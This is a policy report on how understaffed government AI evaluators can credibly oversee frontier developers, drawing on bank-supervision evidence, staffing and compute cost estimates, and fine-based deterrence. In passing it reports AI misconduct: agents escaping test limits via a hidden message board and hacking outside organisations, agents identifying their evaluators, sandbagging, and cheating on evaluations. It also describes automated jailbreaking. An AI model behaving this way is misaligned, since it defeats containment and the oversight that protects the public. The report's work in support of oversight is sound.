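# How Understaffed Public Evaluators Can Credibly Oversee Much Larger AI Developers

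## Public evaluators and the companies they oversee

A public evaluator is a government body that tests artificial intelligence models or reviews the companies that train them. Britain and the United States founded the first two in 2023. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar institutes, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. These bodies focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A few developers train these models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and several companies in China. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, told the newspaper he thought it was necessary because "companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

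A public evaluator has tens of staff, or at most a few hundred. An AI developer has thousands, pays them far better, owns the computers and knows how it built the model. This difference in staff, money, computing power, expertise and information is the capacity gap. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and banks have faced similar gaps for decades, and some have done much better than others.

### Testing a model and reviewing a company

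A frontier model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of whether its safeguards work. For a capability test, the evaluator sets a task of known difficulty and records how far the model gets. For example, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

In a safeguard test, the evaluator's staff act as attackers, known as a red team, and try to extract help that the developer has trained the model to refuse. In a session that The New York Times watched in May 2026, four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of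 OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. According to *Our 2025 year in review*, by its director (Beaumont, 2025), the institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 and had begun to look for sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability because it is being tested.

Test results depend on the evaluator's effort and resources. Evaluators usually cap the computing power a model may use on a task, and the AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the cap changes the capability measured, the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve and how fast the field seems to be moving. Results also depend on the software around the model and on the evaluator's patience to read hundreds of pages of output to see whether a failure came from the model or from a faulty question. A low score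 from a poorly equipped evaluator is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

To review a company, and not just its model, an evaluator has to find out whether a thief could copy the model from the company's servers, what employees let the model do inside the company before anyone outside has seen it, and who can stop a release and whether that person has ever done so. Questioning the model won't reveal the answers, so the evaluator needs records, computer logs, interviews with employees and sometimes a desk in the company's offices.

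The distinction mattered in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got around the limits of a test by communicating over an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) recounts the incident. The company failed to contain its own agents, and a test of the finished product's safeguards would have come too late to catch that failure.

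Developers' internal use of AI is also becoming a larger part of the risk. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter that UK AISI had sent him the day before. The institute warned that developers now use AI to build their next models and that, on the current course, capabilities could outpace the ability to control them, though it called this highly uncertain. The transcript is in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, by the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026). In the same exchange, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

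### Three evaluators, their powers and their budgets

The American body is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its official duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assessing foreign systems. The centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, so it promotes the industry as well as testing its systems.

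No statute establishes CAISI, and nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to act on its findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Two directors started and left in 2026, the first within days, and the White House has been bringing the centre's officials under its direction, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

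Published figures for CAISI's budget run from $10 million to $100 million because they describe different things. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. That is the same amount as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) puts the operational budget at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre is spreading over two years. Another figure, $55 million, covers all of NIST's AI research, of which CAISI's share is the same $10 million, according to a letter to the House appropriators from the advocacy group ARI (2026) and 25 other organisations.

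The larger figures are all proposals or estimates. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. A bill to establish the centre in law, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026, would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, though an authorisation only permits later spending. IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the government has assigned to it. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew exactly what the work would cost.

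IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. The appropriation would pay for about 28 such employees if none of it were spent on computers.

UK AISI, which replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in February 2025, is larger than CAISSI. ABC News puts CAISSI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer, which puts the American funding at $15 million, gives the British institute almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year, so the £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing that The New York Times mentions must be a total for several years. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

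Published headcounts for Britain's AI Security Institute differ. The New York Times reports roughly 100 employees, while the institute claims more than 100 technical staff and also has policy, operations and strategy teams. Transformer estimates that it has over three times as many staff as CAISI, the American centre, which would put CAISI at a few dozen people. The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

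Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that the British institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in 2026, after the new Burnham government abolished its parent department. The move puts the institute close to the prime minister but gives it no authority. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the institute is not a regulator. The committee adds that, because companies cooperate by choice, the institute can't count on testing a model before the public gets it, hearing about incidents, or getting a company to act on a safety concern that the company disputes.

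The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has binding powers to enforce the sections of the EU AI Act that deal with general-purpose models. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research, industrial policy and other parts of the Act.

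For comparison, the table includes two developers that publish audited accounts. Their headcounts come from their annual reports, and *Fortune* reported their spending plans in October 2026.

| Organisation | Status and powers | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Centre within NIST; voluntary agreements only | A few dozen (inferred from Transformer's ratio) | $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026; about $15 million with the loan |
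| UK AISI | Part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet; no regulatory powers | Over 100 technical staff, plus other teams | About $80–90 million a year (inferred); a further £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission; binding powers over general-purpose models | Over 125 (2025), not all on frontier models | Comes out of the Commission's budget |
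| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Developer | About 183,000 (end of 2024) | Up to $205 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 |
| Meta | Developer | About 74,000 (end of 2024) | Up to $145 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 |

Alphabet plans to spend $10 million roughly every 26 minutes. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since most employees of both companies do not work on frontier models and the data centres also serve search, advertising and cloud customers. But a tenth of Alphabet's figure would still be more than 200 times the annual budget of UK AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which work almost entirely on AI, are much smaller than Alphabet but still employ thousands of people each. An evaluator does not need to match these sums, because it checks models rather than training them, but it does have to hire from the same few people and rent the same chips.

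### What the law requires of developers

Four laws matter most. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks), report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires similar frameworks, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and charges developers a levy. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and adds independent audits from 2028. None of the three state laws requires developers to give CAISI a model for testing before release. That testing is voluntary, as is all of UK AISI's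 work with developers.

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. The Commons committee counted ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to access a model, require incident reports or halt a deployment. Burnham has since named independent verification as one of four principles for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and spoke of experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs", but there is no bill on it yet.

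### Capture

A regulator with ample money and legal powers can still be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries actively seek regulation and usually get rules that benefit them, because a few firms with a great deal at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each stand to lose a little.

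Later scholars found this too sweeping. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), hold that capture comes in degrees, that good design can limit it and that critics diagnose it too readily. Before calling something capture, they want evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and worked for it. Their caution is especially relevant to small evaluators. A body with thirty staff will miss some problems and let others pass, and outsiders can mistake this for capture when the real cause is understaffing.

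Companies can influence a public evaluator in four ways. The most obvious is money, because a regulator that depends on payments or gifts from companies has a reason to keep them content. The British package of October 2026 includes a mild example, a new AI Biosecurity Lab that will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to judge either company, but the same gift to an evaluator would be a serious problem.

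Officials may also go easy on a future or former employer. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying post at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called it "a clear conflict of interest", according to the House of Commons letter. By contrast, Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, sold an early stake in Anthropic after joining. Both cases show how few people work in this field and how often the same people have ties to both government and AI companies, but neither is evidence that anyone made a biased decision.

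Companies can also influence an overseer less visibly, through the information they provide. An overseer who learns about a technology mainly from the companies that make it tends to ask the questions those companies have already answered. According to The New York Times, UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their top models, so they depend on what the companies choose to tell them about that subject.

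Regulators who share training, friends and assumptions with the people they regulate can also come to see the public interest as the industry does, even if nobody offers them a bribe or a job. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture. Senior staff at UK AISI came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. Those careers are also why both bodies can test frontier models at all. An evaluator that refused to hire from the industry would protect its independence but lose much of its competence.

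### Four tests of a credible evaluator

In this report, an evaluator is credible if it can get evidence that the company did not select, can detect a serious fault, will report that fault, and its report has consequences. The word can also mean little more than that people respect the evaluator's staff, but the stricter meaning is more useful here. An evaluator that fails any one of these conditions gives the public little protection, however well it meets the others.

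Public evaluators can get evidence most easily when they don't need the developer's permission. CAISSI could assess the Chinese model GLM-5.2 because its developer released it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. For closed models, the developer decides whether evaluators get access. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 for fear of what it could do to computer networks, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. This suggests the institute has a good reputation, but Anthropic could lawfully have refused.

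UK AISI has a good record of finding faults in models. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and its sister model Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. Developers write these documents themselves, so they are an imperfect measure, but the contrast is consistent with the difference in staff. Neither body has a dependable way to find faults inside the companies.

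Whether an evaluator's findings become public depends on who controls publication. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, though it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and the companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

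Developers voluntarily fix many of the weaknesses that UK AISI shows them. In the United States, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026, one of the most drastic steps a government can take against a product. CAISSI appears to have tested the technology only days earlier, but Transformer reports that the test results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

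## How many people and how much computing power are needed

It is hard to tell how much damage a staff shortage does by itself, because understaffed overseers usually have other troubles too, such as weak legal powers or an industry in crisis. Comparing firms by their number of inspectors is also misleading, because regulators send most of their people to the firms that worry them most, so the firms with the most inspectors tend to look the worst. The best evidence comes from banking, where researchers have found cases in which the number of examiners differed for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition. Bank supervisors read loan files, question managers and press them to fix weaknesses, and the people who do this work can leave even if the written rules stay the same.

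### What more bank examiners achieve

In September 1983, the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas, Arkansas and three other states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. These associations, also called thrifts, took deposits and mostly made home loans. Texas had wanted the move since the 1950s, and it was unrelated to the thrifts' health. The relocation packages were meagre, and 37 of the supervision division's 48 employees resigned. That left two field agents to supervise almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, each supervisor normally handled at most three thrifts.

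Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, which followed the same rules but kept their supervisors. By the end of 1985, the district's thrifts had raised the share of their assets in risky property and construction lending by about 7 percentage points more than the others. They also grew 15 to 21 percent faster, and used accounting devices to report more capital while their core capital ratio fell. The extra risk raised their odds of failure by 30 percent. By a rough calculation, the shortage of supervisors caused 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion.

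Two comparisons suggest that falling oil prices did not cause the change, even though Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Similar commercial banks in the same district, which had a different supervisor, did not show it, and thrifts in Arkansas, where oil mattered little, took on more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reports the same pattern.

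In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. The number of examinations that year rose to more than three times the 1985 number, and extra risk stopped building up. Adding staff seems to have helped even though the visitors knew nothing about the local thrifts. But supervision went from almost none to a great deal, so a legislature can't use this episode to decide whether to fund 150 people or 100. Kandrac and Schlusche also cite an earlier study, by Agarwal and colleagues, that found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient they were.

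Evidence on less extreme differences comes from the Federal Reserve, which divides the country into twelve districts whose boundaries date from 1913. Each district's supervisors concentrate on their largest banks, so a mid-sized bank gets more attention in a district of small banks than in a district of large ones. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) matched banks that were among the largest in their district with similar banks that ranked lower in theirs. The top-ranked banks received more than twice the supervisory hours expected for their size, complexity and risk. Their share of bad loans was 15 to 25 percent lower and their earnings were steadier, yet they did not grow more slowly and were no less profitable. Hirtle and colleagues could not rule out that ranking near the top of a district brings other advantages, such as weaker competition.

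Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used the Federal Reserve's time sheets to estimate how additional hours of supervision affect a bank's risk of severe stress. Doubling the hours spent on a bank cuts that risk over the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. For the weakest banks, the reduction is about 8 points. A plain regression shows almost no effect, because supervisors spend more hours on banks they already expect to get into trouble. Eisenbach and colleagues corrected for this by using differences in hours that a bank's own condition doesn't explain, such as those caused by the demands of other banks in the district.

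They also found that supervisors gave safe banks more attention, and risky banks less, than would have minimised the number of banks in distress. Correcting this would have lowered the average chance of severe stress by about 0.17 percentage points. Staffing mattered more. The Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half after the financial crisis. With its 2014 staffing in 2007, bank distress would have been about 10 percent lower through the crisis and its aftermath. So understaffing weakens oversight, and allocating hours better would have recovered only part of the loss.

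Seven of the eight researchers behind these three studies worked for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in showing that supervisors are worth their cost. But leading finance journals published all three, and the researchers reached similar answers by different methods.

Adding supervisors did not prevent Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023. The Federal Reserve had expanded the bank's supervisory team from about 8 people to 20 in 2021. In its spring 2023 review, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that scheduled supervision hours for the bank had fallen by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly. Across the whole system, supervisory headcount fell by 3 percent from 2016 to 2022 while banking assets rose by 37 percent.

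The larger team did find problems, and when the bank failed it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. But supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus. They spent more than seven months drafting an agreement requiring the bank to fix its weaknesses, and the bank collapsed before they delivered it. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners already had considerable tools and needed to focus on the risks that mattered. This argument fits the bank's last year better than the years before, when a team of eight supervised a bank that tripled in size.

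### An estimate for AI

The banking evidence applies best to reviews of companies, because a developer that expects nobody to look at its security or its internal use of models has much the same temptation as a thrift in Texas in 1984. It applies less well to model testing, where evaluators have no settled measure like a capital ratio to check. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that a bank 10 percent larger needs only about 6 percent more supervision, so a few large firms are easier to supervise than many small ones. That is encouraging for frontier AI, which has few developers, though the finding may not transfer.

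*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct estimate of how many people an AI evaluator needs. It examines nine auditing regimes for high-risk industries, eight of them American and the ninth a European Union regime for online platforms. For seven of the American regimes, it estimates how many public employees work on audits, then scales the number to the size of the US advanced AI industry, which it puts at $25 billion.

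| Regime | Public staff on audits | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities products | 30 | Under 30 |
| Telecommunications devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

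The public bodies with the most staff, after scaling, mostly examine dangerous products themselves instead of overseeing private auditors. Stein and colleagues think the risks of frontier AI are similar in severity and uncertainty to those of aviation and nuclear power, and conclude that a country like the United States would need "100s" of auditing staff. In aviation and medical devices, 70 to 90 percent of the staff are technical specialists.

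Stein and colleagues rightly call this a "first, simplistic estimate". They note that an industry's revenue need not track the demand for audits. The 40 people who check the cybersecurity of nuclear plants become as many as 2,000 after scaling only because that industry is small. Under this method, an evaluator would also have to double its staff whenever AI revenue doubled, even if the number of models stayed the same. The figures also describe how many people regulators have rather than how many they need. The estimate is useful mainly for its order of magnitude, which can be checked against a count of the actual work.

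### The cost of a thorough test

An AI agent tries something, reads the result and tries again. Each round costs money because it uses tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An agent that reaches the evaluator's cap on computing power fails the task, even if it would have succeeded with another hour.

UK AISI warned about these caps in July 2026 in *More compute, more capability*. The underlying study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, tested up to 12 frontier models on seven sets of tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*, larger compute budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent, with notable gains in cybersecurity. Newer models gained the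 most. An evaluator that keeps the same cap every year will therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last and think progress is slower than it is.

The error matters most for cyberattacks, because a criminal group or a hostile state may spend far more on one valuable target than an evaluator spends on one task. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that UK AISI told policymakers to read any estimate of cyber risk alongside the computing budget behind it, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

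A note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, suggests that a model's plain score is good enough if it barely changes as spending rises, but that the measure has to take spending into account if the score keeps climbing. An evaluator can start with a small budget and raise it in steps until the score levels off. If the money runs out first, the evaluator has found only a lower bound on the model's ability and should report it as one.

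As a hypothetical example, suppose a test for one risk area has 100 tasks, the evaluator runs each task ten times, and each attempt costs $20. One test then costs $20,000, and testing 20 models a year in four risk areas costs $1.6 million. If the evaluator raises the token limit for each attempt tenfold and the agents use all of it, the total rises to $16 million, which is more than CAISI's appropriation. The Decoder reports that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises with the time a human expert would take, so testing will also cost more as models take on longer tasks.

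Evaluators can save some of this money. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise. A developer could also waive the charge for using its model. That would help an evaluator with little money, but it would give the developer some influence over how thoroughly the evaluator could test the model.

### Keeping dangerous tests contained

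To find the limits of a model's hacking ability, evaluators switch off some of its safeguards and give it tools and sometimes internet access. The test environment then has to confine an agent that is good at breaking out of such environments.

In 2026, agents in a routine UK AISI cybersecurity test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The incident was more severe than the institute had anticipated, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The institute ended the tests it was running, quarantined the environments and disabled access to the models for all its users, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. A small evaluator loses testing time as well as reputation in an incident like this, because it can't test new models until the environment is safe again. On 1 October the institute described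 the security changes it had made and acknowledged that work remained.

Agents can also learn too much about the evaluator without escaping. In an experiment that UK AISI published in April 2026, an agent in a closed environment on the institute's research platform worked out the institute's name, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite countermeasures. A model that can tell who is testing it could behave better because it is being tested.

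An evaluator therefore needs engineers to build and attack its own test environments, and people to watch dangerous tests while they run. A larger evaluator can spread this staffing over more tests than a body of twenty people can, so the smaller body might do better to run its riskiest tests in a partner's facility.

### How far AI tools can replace examiners

Automated tests produce more text than one person can practically read. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI examined 6,390 records of agents at work, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages. It found broken tools and refusals, both of which can lower a score and be mistaken for inability. At ten minutes per record, one person would need 1,065 hours, or more than six months of full-time work, to read them all.

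AI is well suited to the first pass through such records. UK AISI's tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the original transcript. The institute's engineers have also used frontier models to look for security weaknesses in its research platform. There is little published evidence on how many staff hours these tools save, so a legislature shouldn't yet cut an evaluator's headcount because of them.

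People will still have to do some of the work for now. UK AISI found in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cybersecurity evaluations, so a person has to decide whether a model's success was real. Reviews of companies depend even more on people, because AI can search a developer's logs but can't replace interviews with its staff.

The best tools also come from the companies under review. If an evaluator uses a developer's model to judge that developer's next model, the two may share blind spots, and the older model may miss behaviour that the newer one has inherited. The developer might also see the evaluator's questions, raise its prices or withdraw access during a dispute. A model could also do the work badly on purpose. UK AISI already tests whether frontier models would sabotage AI safety research, and reading test records for a safety evaluator is similar work.

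An evaluator can limit this dependence by checking one company's model with another's, or by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where no developer can watch the work or cut it off. UK AISI found in 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That should be good enough for much of the reading, though the gap may be larger in other kinds of work. Staff should also reread a random sample of the records and plant known faults in others to learn how often the AI reader misses faults. These checks take up some of the hours the tools save.

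### A staffing calculation

Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, the evaluator tests each in four risk areas, and each test takes eight person-weeks. That makes 640 person-weeks. If each employee has 40 working weeks a year for testing, 16 people can do it.

But developers don't space their releases evenly, and they won't wait months for a result. If each test has to finish in two weeks, it needs four people, and a single release occupies all 16. Three releases at once need 48. The number of staff an evaluator needs therefore depends on its workload in the busiest weeks rather than the yearly average.

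| Situation | Testers needed |
|---|---|
| 20 releases spread evenly over the year | 16 |
| Three releases at once, two weeks for each test | 48 |
| Three releases at once, four weeks for each test | 24 |
| Three releases at once, two weeks, 12 people per risk area | 144 |

The last row uses Stein and colleagues' assumption that a demanding audit may need up to a dozen people for a single threat. Longer review windows reduce the peak, but reviews of different releases would then overlap more often.

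If releases fell at random through the year and each took two weeks to test, three or more would be in testing at once about 4 percent of the time, or roughly two weeks a year. Two or more would overlap about 18 percent of the time. Real releases probably cluster more than this, because developers respond to their rivals. A team of 16 would be overbooked for at least nine weeks a year, and in those weeks it would have to rush, skip a risk area or let a model be released untested.

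With 48 testers, two-thirds of the capacity would be free over the year. That time is useful because evaluators also have to secure their test environments and write new tests, since models soon outgrow the old ones. But a finance ministry that looks only at the average workload will see idle staff and may cut them.

None of these figures includes reviews of the companies themselves. The team supervising Silicon Valley Bank grew from about 8 people to 20 when the bank became large. An evaluator that assigned teams of that size to five developers would need another 40 to 100 people. This is only a rough guide, because a bank is not an AI company and the team of 20 still acted too late. Adding these reviewers to 48 testers gives a total of about 90 to 150 people, not counting managers, lawyers and most of the engineers. With a dozen people per risk area, the total approaches 250. Counting the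 work therefore gives an estimate in the low hundreds, as Stein and colleagues' comparison did.

UK AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, could handle the 48-person peak but would struggle to add full company reviews. CAISSI, with a few dozen people in all, probably could not handle the peak. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, 48 testers would cost $16.8 million a year, again more than CAISSI's appropriation.

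An evaluator can borrow people for the busiest weeks instead of employing them all year. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms, with contracts agreed in advance so they can start quickly. Foreign institutes can help too, though dividing the tests between them makes more sense than lending staff. In the 1986 banking blitz, other districts could spare 250 people because the emergency was in only one district, whereas a new frontier model reaches every country's evaluator in the same week. In a joint exercise in 2025, Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information while Britain's AI Security Institute led on cybersecurity. The British and American bodies also evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in 2026. Dividing the tests works only if each government trusts the other's results and the developer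 gives both of them access.

Even then, the staff will have more work than they can do in some weeks, so the evaluator should decide beforehand which tests to drop. Bank supervisors face a similar choice when banks in a Federal Reserve district get into distress. They spend fewer hours on small banks but no fewer on large ones, according to a column by Eisenbach and colleagues for VoxEU. An AI evaluator that did the same would keep testing the best-known developers and neglect a smaller one, even if its model was more dangerous.

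## Making a small number of inspections deter

Even a well-staffed evaluator will leave most of what a developer does unchecked. The public's safety therefore depends largely on how the developer behaves in its unchecked work, which depends on what it expects to happen if that work is inspected. Economists have studied this problem since Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s, and the basic condition for deterrence fits on one line.

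### When a shortcut pays

Suppose a developer can gain an amount G from a shortcut, such as skipping security work that it promised in its safety framework. Let p be the chance that the evaluator inspects that part of the company, d the chance that an inspection finds the fault, and F the penalty that follows. The developer pays only if the evaluator both inspects and finds the fault, so on average the shortcut costs it p × d × F. A company that cares only about money therefore complies when:

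p × d × F ≥ G

Suppose a shortcut is worth $40 million to a company. If p is 0.25 and d is 0.5, the evaluator has a one-in-eight chance of catching it, so the fine has to be eight times the gain, or $320 million, to deter it. If the company must also do the work it skipped, and so loses the gain, a fine of $280 million is enough.

Doubling the number of inspections, or making each one certain to find the fault, would halve the necessary fine to $160 million. But a small evaluator can usually inspect more often only by spending less time on each visit. If doubling p to 0.5 reduced d to 0.2, the chance of catching the shortcut would drop from 12.5 to 10 percent, and the fine would have to rise to $400 million. A few thorough inspections may therefore deter more than many quick ones.

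### Fines in the AI laws

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. A 2026 amendment cut these maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

A $1 million fine can't deter the $40 million shortcut even if the evaluator is certain to inspect and find it, because the company would still keep $39 million after paying. The original $10 million fine would not have deterred it either. To reach $320 million in fines, the attorney general would have to prove 108 separate violations and win the maximum for each. The penalty for operating without a current disclosure statement is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid levy. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, about the cost of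 one technical employee at CAISSI.

The European Union ties its maximum fine to the size of the company. *Article 101* of the AI Act sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover above about $10.7 billion could therefore be fined $320 million. For Alphabet, which had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, the maximum would be about $10.5 billion.

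The table shows the largest gain that each maximum fine would deter if the chance of catching the shortcut were one in eight.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $125,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $375,000 |
| RAISE Act before the amendment, first violation | $10 million | $1.25 million |
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | $125,000 |
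| EU AI Act, turnover of €500 million or less | €15 million | €1.9 million |
| EU AI Act, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | €75 million |

These are maximums, and a developer will base its decision on the fine it expects. The Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and whether the fine is proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding documents, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. Without that power, a company with something to hide could keep inspectors out, and d would be close to zero.

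The EU has not yet fined anyone under these rules. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Formal investigations could open in December or January, though the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

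It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned this. Such doubts weaken deterrence, because the fine given by the formula is large enough only if every fault the evaluator finds is fined. If only half were, the $320 million fine in the example would have to be $640 million.

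### Where the formula breaks down

Some harms are larger than any fine a company could pay. The RAISE Act is meant to prevent single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The fine for a first violation is $1 million. Raising it would help only up to a point, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

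Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $100 million to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, so the precaution is well worth the cost to society. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million, and it saves money by doing nothing. A law that made it pay for as much of the damage as it could afford would not change this. For risks of this size, someone has to check the precautions beforehand and be able to stop a release.

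The formula also doesn't describe honest mistakes, because a company that believes its safeguards work isn't weighing a fine against a gain. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that a misconfiguration had connected its supposedly closed tests to the internet. A larger fine might have made the company check its settings more carefully, but nobody had chosen to take the risk for profit. The EU can fine developers only for intentional or negligent infringements, which allows for mistakes that a careful company could also make.

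Punishing mistakes too heavily can also discourage companies from reporting them. If a developer that hides an incident faces a one-in-eight chance of a $1 million fine, hiding it costs $125,000 on average. A larger penalty for a self-reported incident would make hiding it cheaper than reporting it. Penalties for concealment should therefore be much higher than penalties for the mistake.

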